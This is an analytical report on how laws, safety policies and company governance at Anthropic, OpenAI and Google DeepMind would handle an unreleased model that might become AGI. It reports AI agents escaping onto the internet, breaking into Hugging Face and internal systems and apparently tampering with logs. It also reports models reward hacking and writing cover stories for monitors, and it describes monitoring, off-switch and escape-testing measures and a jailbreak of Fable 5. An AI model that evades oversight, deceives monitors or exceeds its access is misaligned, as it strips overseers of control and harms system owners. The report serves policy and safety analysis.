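None of California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice requires a developer to announce that an unreleased model might become AGI. The two American laws come closest with their duties on "catastrophic risk". California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most of the duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

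The amended RAISE Act, as introduced in the New York State Assembly (2026), uses the same definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers sign the EU's voluntary code to show that they comply with the AI Act. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises the code's main deadlines, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that its duties on incidents apply throughout a model's life, including before release.

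| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Send the state's emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Send a similar summary to a state office, which must agree to any other schedule | Maintain a general safety framework; a detailed report is due only before the model goes on the market |
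| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within two days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who deal with the risk of critical incidents | No protection in the Act itself | The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act |
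| Source | California Legislature | New York State Assembly; Kwon and Casper | BCLP; Kwon and Casper |

The two American laws require a public report on a model only when the developer makes it available to others. For an internal model, officials get a confidential summary without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for independently checking the summary. Developers must also explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". A developer can retrain a model every day between summaries, and it decides which changes are large enough to disclose.

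The rules on incidents would leave out many useful warnings. SB 53 counts an event as a critical safety incident if stolen weights or loss of control lead to death or injury, or if a catastrophic risk causes harm. None of this happened in the Hugging Face breach. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents' attempts to tamper with logs might qualify, but a company's lawyers could argue that they don't.

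California's reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers a critical incident, while New York's runs from when the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that one has occurred. New York's rule makes it harder for a developer to excuse a late report by saying that one team failed to tell another.

SB 53 bars developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. But the term covers only staff whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents. A researcher who trains models and thinks one is close to AGI may not be covered, although older California law gives employees more general protection when they report violations. SB 53 also does not protect staff who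 talk to journalists, as the OpenAI employees did.

Large developers must also let covered employees raise concerns anonymously and give them monthly updates on the investigation. Each director must receive these reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter, except for any report that accuses that director. This gives the board information that doesn't depend on what the chief executive chooses to tell it.

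SB 53's penalties are small. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law counts as large, and only the attorney general can sue (California Legislature). A developer takes a greater legal risk by lying than by staying silent, since both American laws ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Kwon and Casper read the EU's AI Act as probably covering most internal use, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Officials can also request more documents, but they need to know that there is something to ask about, and they see few signs of a model that is used only inside a company.

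### Signs of a hidden model

Outsiders can learn a lot about a released model from users' reports, researchers' tests and rivals' scrutiny. If they suspect that a company is hiding a stronger model, they have to look for indirect signs of it.

The most reliable sign that a stronger system exists is a result that no public model can produce. Mills gives two examples from mathematics: an unreleased version of Claude behind a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model that helped solve hundreds of problems. Outsiders can test whether public models fall short by giving them the same problems and plenty of computing power. But success in mathematics doesn't show that a model can do most other intellectual work, and a company that wanted to hide a model would not publish the model's results.

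Unexplained computing use is much weaker evidence. Analysts can estimate how many chips a company has and how much electricity its data centres draw, then subtract what its customers seem to use. Suppose they estimate the total at 100 units and customers' use at 70, and each estimate could be off by 20 units either way. The remainder could be anything from zero to 70 units. Even with an exact figure, analysts could not tell whether the company was training a candidate model or running thousands of failed experiments.

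Leaks show that insiders are worried more reliably than they show what a model can do. Mills drew on enough people that one person's grievance is unlikely to explain the story. But few employees see all the evidence, and those who talk to reporters may be more alarmed than those who don't. Documents are stronger evidence than recollections, as the OpenAI emails showed.

A hidden model sometimes leaves traces on other people's computers. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, and an intrusion of unusual speed and scale might point to AI agents. But outsiders would struggle to tell which company's model was responsible, or whether the intruder was a skilled group of human hackers using AI. A well-guarded model would leave no such traces, because they appear only after containment has failed.

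Silence can also be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. He was right, though Soviet spies had already reported on the British project. A frontier developer that stops publishing in one field, or goes unusually long without a release, may be hiding a breakthrough, but it may just as well have had a failed training run or a shortage of chips. Redactions are somewhat more informative, because SB 53 requires a developer that removes material from its published safety documents to describe, as far as secrecy allows, the kind of material and the reason for removing it. The developer must also keep the full text for five years.

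## Going on, holding, releasing or destroying the model

A developer whose model might become AGI has six broad options. It can train the model further, stop training but use it internally, give it to selected users, release it, put it in secure storage or delete it. It can also combine these, for instance by storing one model while training its successor. It can reverse any of these decisions except deleting the weights or publishing them.

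### The six options

Training the model further does the most to protect the developer's lead. The developer spends money now in the hope of a better product later. The danger starts before training ends, because developers train agents by letting them act, and OpenAI's agents found a way onto the internet during training. Developers save copies of the weights along the way, so they can return to an earlier version, but this doesn't undo what an agent has already done, and researchers would still know which methods worked.

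If the company stops training but keeps using the model internally, outsiders can't misuse it and rivals can't train their own models on its answers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic used its unreleased Model 2 this way, "heavily" for coding, work by agents and generating data. The model earns nothing directly, but it can extend the company's lead by speeding up work on its successor. The company can switch it off in a day, though the code and training data it has produced will remain in later models unless someone removes them.

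Giving the model to selected users brings in some revenue and reveals little to rivals, but each new user could leak information or have a password stolen. The company can withdraw access at any time as long as the weights stay on its own servers. It can also release the model widely and restrict only some of its abilities. In September OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

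General release earns the most and lets thousands of outside researchers look for faults that staff missed. It also lets criminals look for a *jailbreak*, a way around the model's safeguards. A company that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June, though this breaks its customers' products. Publishing the weights makes withdrawal impossible because anyone can keep a copy, and they can also strip out the safeguards.

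Locking the model away means encrypting the weights and cutting off access, as OpenAI did with its prototype after the Hugging Face breach. This removes nearly all the danger from that model while preserving it for study. But the company stops earning revenue from it, and rivals start to catch up. The company could also unlock it later, under a new chief executive or after a bad financial year.

If the company deletes every copy of the weights, including backups and versions saved during training, nobody can steal them and the company can't later decide to use them. But staff who still have the code, the data and the know-how can train a similar model, so deletion probably provides only months of safety. It also destroys evidence that investigators may need. Deletion makes most sense if the company can't protect the weights and has little more to learn from them.

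How much of its lead a company loses during a hold depends on how much of its research continues. Suppose a company is *L* months ahead and holds for *h* months, while its research continues at a fraction *s* of normal speed and its rivals keep their pace. Its lead falls to *L* − *h*(1 − *s*). With invented figures, a company that is three months ahead and stops all research for six weeks ends up a month and a half ahead. If internal use of the model keeps research going at 60% of normal speed, the company is still 2.4 months ahead. But the research that preserves its lead may be work that the company ought to stop during the hold.

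The effect on revenue is harder to predict. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT before Claude came out and became the best-known company in the field. But *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening when it announced a six-week training delay on 30 November 2026. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or they may have thought the delay was too short to matter.

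### Why an internal model can still be dangerous

Some people at Anthropic and OpenAI want to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally, according to an account Mills gave on 24 November. Many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. As models improved, they had become better at cheating to earn rewards in training. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Employees also feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

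OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that the company's responsibility began in training, and that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Mills published no test results, so the article is better evidence that staff are divided than of what the models can do. But Anthropic is right about internal models, for at least four reasons.

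An internal model can speed up AI research even more than a released one if its developer gives it more computing power. Amodei has proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more powerful model to improve the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. A wait helps only if the company uses it for tests and would act on a bad result. Anthropic also warns in its scaling policy that a misaligned model might interfere with the evidence about whether its successors are safe.

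Thieves can steal a model even if its developer hasn't released it. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect the weights to roughly the fourth level of a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND, a level that should stop most well-funded attackers. Anthropic itself promises only ambitious research projects aimed at that kind of security.

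A model can also act against its own developer. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's internal systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that the company was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

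Finally, whoever controls the model may gain unusual power. An executive who wants to do something illegal normally needs help from many employees, any of whom can refuse or report it. A sufficiently capable model could replace most of them. Anthropic therefore recommends controls that even the chief executive can't get around. Mills reports that some people want the most capable models to stay inside the leading companies, which would sell products in business, science and mathematics. This would make misuse by outsiders harder but leave a few companies with abilities nobody else has.

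Releasing a model doesn't remove these dangers, because the company usually keeps using it internally. Internal use alone is therefore safer than release in most respects, but much less safe than securing the model and not using it.

### When companies have promised to stop

Anthropic published the first frontier safety policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features that recur in them. The promises of the three leading companies have become more dependent on what rivals do:

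| Date | Company | Rule on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause training if safety procedures fall behind. Anthropic may loosen this in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Stop developing a model if its risk is still "critical" after safeguards. |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Consider putting deployment or development on hold if the available safeguards may not be enough. |
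| October 2024 | Anthropic | Do not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic may lower the standard if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones. |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | The company's use of its own safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Do not deploy a "High" model, or continue developing a "Critical" one, without sufficient safeguards. OpenAI may lower them if a rival goes ahead with weaker ones. |
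| February 2026 | Anthropic | Delay a highly capable model only in certain competitive situations. |

Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had always said it might do so if rivals did not make similar commitments. Until February 2026, however, Anthropic had to stop unless it invoked an exception or changed the policy. It now has to stop only under particular conditions. The company's reason for the change was that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

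Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving a model that crosses its threshold for automated research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It must then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

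This leaves out a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. The leading American companies are so close together that such a race is the most likely case. The standard of evidence also makes a delay less likely, because neither duty applies if Anthropic can't tell how close its rivals are or how careful they have been.

The policy makes it harder for Anthropic to go ahead quietly. If the company judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, and justifies continuing partly by arguing that its own models add little to that risk, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors, must explicitly approve the risk report. In April, Anthropic also clarified in the policy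 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz welcomed the candour of the February rewrite but objected to its content. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would instead release models whenever it found its own arguments reasonable. That is a fair description of what the policy requires, but Anthropic has since held back models when no rule obliged it to.

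OpenAI's exception has more conditions. Before lowering its safeguards, OpenAI must confirm that a rival has gone ahead without comparable ones and judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than that rival. Even so, OpenAI could lower its safeguards a little further each time the least careful company lowered its own.

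Since August, OpenAI has been rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would reverse the usual burden of proof, because a company would need a documented reason to continue, rather than being free to continue until the model reached a set threshold. OpenAI admits that it can't yet make these documents as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

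### Mythos Preview and other cases from 2026

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, saying the model was extremely good at getting past cyber defences and too dangerous to release. Anthropic gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model.

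The decision drew Washington's attention, and by early May the White House was considering a working group to oversee testing before release. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the idea in a statement (Hardin, 2026, *White House working group on AI*). He argued that no single company should have the discretion to release systems that could undermine national security.

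On 9 June, nine weeks after withholding Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards. It kept Mythos 5, the version without those safeguards, from the public. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* pointed out that if users could easily jailbreak Fable, they might get the abilities that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. The next day somebody published a jailbreak on X. Anthropic examined it and found that it produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities", according to The Next Web.

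The government disagreed. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had reported the jailbreak, and that Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) identifies the source of the warning as Amazon, a Project Glasswing company. Anthropic said that officials had not identified specific concerns. The restricted release gave defenders nine weeks' head start, but it did not lead to agreement on whether the safeguards were good enough for a wider release.

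In August, OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities. It suspended about two weeks of reinforcement learning and paused its largest training run. That month, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model had reached "Critical". With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released it, with stronger safeguards. The framework allows this, so in practice a "Critical" rating can lead to only a delay of weeks and some restrictions on users if the company's leaders decide that the safeguards are sufficient.

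Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January, before there was a model that could misbehave, and said no incident had prompted the decision. It also postponed the general release of some new models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company limited staff use of one frontier model while it improved monitoring.

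A commenter under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for later stages of training, as it might have done without a pause. Outsiders could not settle this without seeing how Anthropic used its computing power. Its staffing decisions are more convincing evidence of a real sacrifice. Nolan reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders from the teams that build its models.

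OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out new requirements for research and internal use as well as release. Researchers contain models in isolated environments, and the company tests a model's alignment before deploying it internally. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) adds that OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools. These rules address the Hugging Face breach more directly than a stricter check before release would, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack.

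### How a hold works

Companies have published little about how they would carry out a hold. The group Guidelight AI Standards graded five developers' public containment plans. OpenAI scored highest, with 3 out of 5, mostly because it had paused work and described the steps. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content*, which reports the grades, mentions a legal reason for publishing little, since a company that breaks a very specific promise might face a claim for deceptive marketing.

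Whoever orders a hold must first define what it covers. After disclosing its models' break-ins in July, Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also suspended the riskier reinforcement learning exercises for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed most reinforcement learning but not all, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Staff could still use the models for other work. A narrow hold like this is enough if the company knows which activity is dangerous. It may not know this about a candidate model, so it should probably stop everything first and then permit particular uses.

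Running agents come next, because they can do harm while people are still discussing the scope. OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, according to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). Detection takes longer. Constantin reports that OpenAI checks every token, the small pieces of text that a model produces, using about 20% extra computing power, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. A fast off switch is of limited use if agents have half an hour to act before anyone knows, and it can't stop programs they have already left on other people's computers. The company has to warn the owners and replace any passwords the agents may have seen.

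Most staff then lose access to the model. Anthropic's 2024 security plans describe suitable controls for the few who keep it. These controls require a reason, another employee's approval and a hardware security device for each request for the weights, and the access expires. Cutting off everyone would be safer in the short run, but it would prevent researchers from finding out what went wrong. The company also needs a list of every copy, including backups, saved training versions and anything it has given to outside evaluators. It can encrypt one or two copies for study, along with the training records and agents' logs, and delete the other copies.

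A hold achieves little unless people use the time. In the summer Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams and gave its pretraining researchers security work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For a candidate model, researchers should also search the training records for when the bad behaviour began, retrain the model and check whether the behaviour has gone or the model has only learned to hide it.

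The hardest part is deciding when to restart. Anthropic's reassigned teams had to meet predetermined security criteria before returning to their old jobs. But Amodei said only that the pretraining delay could last longer if the company was not satisfied by January. A company under pressure to resume can persuade itself that it is satisfied, so when the hold begins, it should write down what evidence it will require before restarting. For example, it could require that hired attackers fail to steal the weights, that monitors catch staged escape attempts, and that an outside evaluator agree with the company's interpretation of the results.

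Even if monitors catch all 100 staged escape attempts, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. If 700 agents tried to escape, roughly the number that attacked Hugging Face, about 21 would get through at that rate. Real attempts may also be harder to spot than staged ones. The company can limit the damage from a mistake by restarting in stages, at first with a few agents, no internet access and no work on the next model.

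## Who can order a stop inside a company

A chief executive can stop a training run in an afternoon without asking the board. Anyone else would find it much harder to stop a run against the chief executive's wishes. Directors, trustees, investors and staff all have some influence, and the three leading companies divide that influence differently.

### Formal authority at the three companies

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
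|---|---|---|---|
| Can block a release | Chief executive; board | Chief executive; board; the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee | Its own leaders; Alphabet's chief executive and board |
| Can block training | Chief executive; board | Chief executive; board; the committee's power is less clear | The same people |
| Can remove the chief executive | Board | Board | Alphabet's management; Alphabet's board can remove Alphabet's own chief executive |
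| Chooses the directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of seven; founders' share normally decides the other three | OpenAI Foundation | Alphabet's shareholders, among whom two founders hold most of the votes |

Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the company sold shares to the public, describes the Trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees. They can elect and remove a majority of the board, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the same filing states they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Trustees who want to halt a model therefore have to persuade the directors they chose, or replace them. They should at least hear about some decisions early. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops,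 reports that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model.

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled in October. A global health executive chairs the Trust, and the other trustees are the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". In a technical dispute about a candidate model, the trustees would rely heavily on what Anthropic's staff told them. The trustees choose their own colleagues, after notifying the board's nominating committee. That committee includes Daniela Amodei, who is the company's president, the chair of its board and the chief executive's sister. Nasdaq's rules normally require independent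 directors on this committee, but KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Anthropic is exempt because the Trust controls the board.

The seven co-founders have separate power through a company they own, which holds a single share carrying 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. That is enough to elect the three directors whom the Trust doesn't choose. If most of the founders can't agree how to vote, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. According to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The Trust can outvote the founders on the board, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust until the share lapses.

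OpenAI has a simpler chain of command. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of the company that builds the models and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. Delaware's attorney general, who obtained these terms, explicitly mentioned halting a release but not halting training. The committee could try to stop a training run by calling the halt a safeguard. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also lets the board reverse executives' decisions. But when the structure took effect, every director of the foundation except the committee's chair also sat on the company's board, so mostly the same people would have decided whether the foundation should overrule the company.

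Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years seeking more legal independence and failed to get it. Its safety councils can advise against a release or a training run, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule them. Alphabet's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held just over half of its shareholder votes in 2025. If they and the chief executive agreed to stop or continue a model, nobody inside the company could overrule them.

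### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board's greatest power is to dismiss the chief executive, and the best-known attempt by an AI company's board to use it failed within five days. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed the president, Greg Brockman, as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company.

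The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman. They had no duty to maximise investors' profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, but it had no seat on the board and learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. But the directors gave few details, so staff and investors had little reason to take their side. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted for the dismissal and now said he regretted it.

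Money helps explain the revolt. Employees had been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft also had the computing power and the rights to OpenAI's technology that a breakaway group would need. If the directors had held firm, they might soon have been in charge of a company with almost no researchers. Late on Tuesday they agreed to bring Altman back, and three of the four who had voted against him left the board.

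Altman's dismissal is weak evidence of whether a board can stop a particular model, because the board was not trying to stop one. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the events for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. It found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products or the pace of development. But two of the departed directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, drew a wider lesson, writing that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

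OpenAI then enlarged its board, tightened its rules on conflicts of interest and set up a hotline for whistleblowers. It created the safety committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, but by September it had removed him from the committee and made it independent. The committee is the most useful of these reforms for a candidate model because directors can now hold back a release without first dismissing the chief executive. But none of the reforms prevents staff from leaving for a rival or a supplier from helping them.

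### What directors owe to the public

Anthropic and the company controlled by the OpenAI Foundation are both *public benefit corporations*. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

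This gives directors legal cover for an expensive hold but doesn't oblige them to order one. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* acknowledges that the legal form does not make directors directly accountable to anyone except shareholders, which is why the company added the Trust. Delaware law allows only shareholders to sue directors for failing to strike that balance, so someone who fears the next model but owns no shares can't bring this kind of claim. In a listed company, the shareholders suing need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would be enough.

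Even a shareholder would struggle to win in court. Courts leave a board's decision about how to balance competing interests alone if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and reached a result that some person of sound judgement might approve. A board that read a model's test results would probably meet that standard whether it halted the model or continued.

OpenAI's directors have a stricter duty on paper. Delaware's attorney general required them to consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding safety and security questions. But it is hard to decide which questions those are. Executives could describe the choice between a six-week and a six-month hold as business planning, and directors would then be free to weigh the revenue.

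Alphabet's board could hold back a model, since directors have wide freedom to judge what protects a company's long-term value. But Alphabet is an ordinary corporation with no public purpose in its charter, so the directors would have to justify the decision by its benefit to shareholders.

### Paying for a stop

Anthropic can afford a short stop. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts its commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, at about $900 billion over many years. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after 30 September, or about $8 billion every six weeks. Anthropic owes most of this even if it stops training, but it can use the idle training chips to serve customers. It also expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November, on top of earlier funds that Mowshowitz put at $131 billion.

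A long stop would be more dangerous for Anthropic, because it has ordered computing power on the assumption that its revenue will keep growing. Revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. If rivals released better models during the stop and customers moved to them, Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips it had ordered to serve those customers. OpenAI has the same problem. In November 2025, Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years.

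Some of Anthropic's suppliers are also its lenders and shareholders. After the share sales, Amazon owned nearly 15% of the company and Google, whose own AI subsidiary competes with Anthropic, owned about 13%. Their shares carry no general vote, but their contracts may matter more than votes would. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google could tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If Anthropic held back a release for safety, it could miss such a target just when it needed the money. Broadcom offers to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to rent the chips it supplies, at 9% interest that is added to the debt instead of being due in cash. Interest on the full amount would be about $3.8 billion in the first year. Zinner found no evidence that any supplier had used its rights to put pressure on Anthropic.

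### Two decisions about going public

Anthropic listed its shares in November. Risk factors filled 93 of the 335 pages in the prospectus it filed in October, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, according to *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026). They ran to nearly 70,000 words, more than four times as many as Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Anthropic warned investors that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, and that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention.

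These warnings make a stop somewhat easier, because an investor who bought shares after reading them can hardly claim to be surprised by a safety delay. Disclosing the danger also protects Anthropic if it continues and something goes wrong. A prospectus tells investors about risks to their money but doesn't commit the company to any particular response.

Other parts of the filing suggest that the company would continue. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's central business plan as "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and says the company told investors it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve this. He also notes that, apart from accepting embedded evaluators, Anthropic presented pacing as something the whole industry would have to do. If the board halted automated research, it would be stopping the plan on which Anthropic had just raised more than $100 billion.

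Public shareholders can't vote to reverse such a decision because, according to the filing, they generally can't affect the outcome of any vote, "regardless of how they vote". They can sell, however, and a fall in the share price would hurt everyone who owns shares. Each co-founder has about 240 million ordinary shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price, so a 10% drop would cost each of them about $2 billion on paper. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings, which should weaken their personal incentive to protect the share price. Employees who are counting on their shares to buy a house may care more about it.

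Altman decided against taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying in September that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company (Berkowitz). He later said the delay would last until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". A private company doesn't have its share price quoted every day, and it can explain a pause to a few dozen investors in confidence. But those investors still want a return, and Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The delay also let OpenAI put off publishing its finances and risks in a prospectus.

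The technology critic Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei's fears are sincere but come second to his commercial ambitions, since he "is not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic's next move is some evidence against this, because it announced its six-week training delay 11 days after the listing, when investor alarm could have done the most damage. But six weeks is a small sacrifice, and nobody yet knows how shareholders would react to a six-month delay.

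### What staff can do

An engineer can refuse to work on a model, but that rarely stops the project, because a colleague can take over. Refusal works better when many people refuse together or when the company can't replace them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025.

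Employees may lose bargaining power just as a model that might become AGI appears, because the model could replace many of them. Staff who control the data centres or the model's weights would keep more influence than those whose work the model can already do.

Resigning is a clearer signal, partly because people who resign can give up so much. Until May 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and could cancel the shares of anyone who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now directs the AI Futures Project, refused even though he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the news site Vox exposed it. Resignations also weaken safety, because the people who leave are often the ones most likely to object next time, and they lose access to the evidence.

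On 8 September 2026 the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing "straight to self-improving superintelligence" and cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. He expected AI systems to be able to "hack anything" soon. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* that Coxon gave up his equity to leave ten weeks before the company's listing, which suggests that his warning was sincere.

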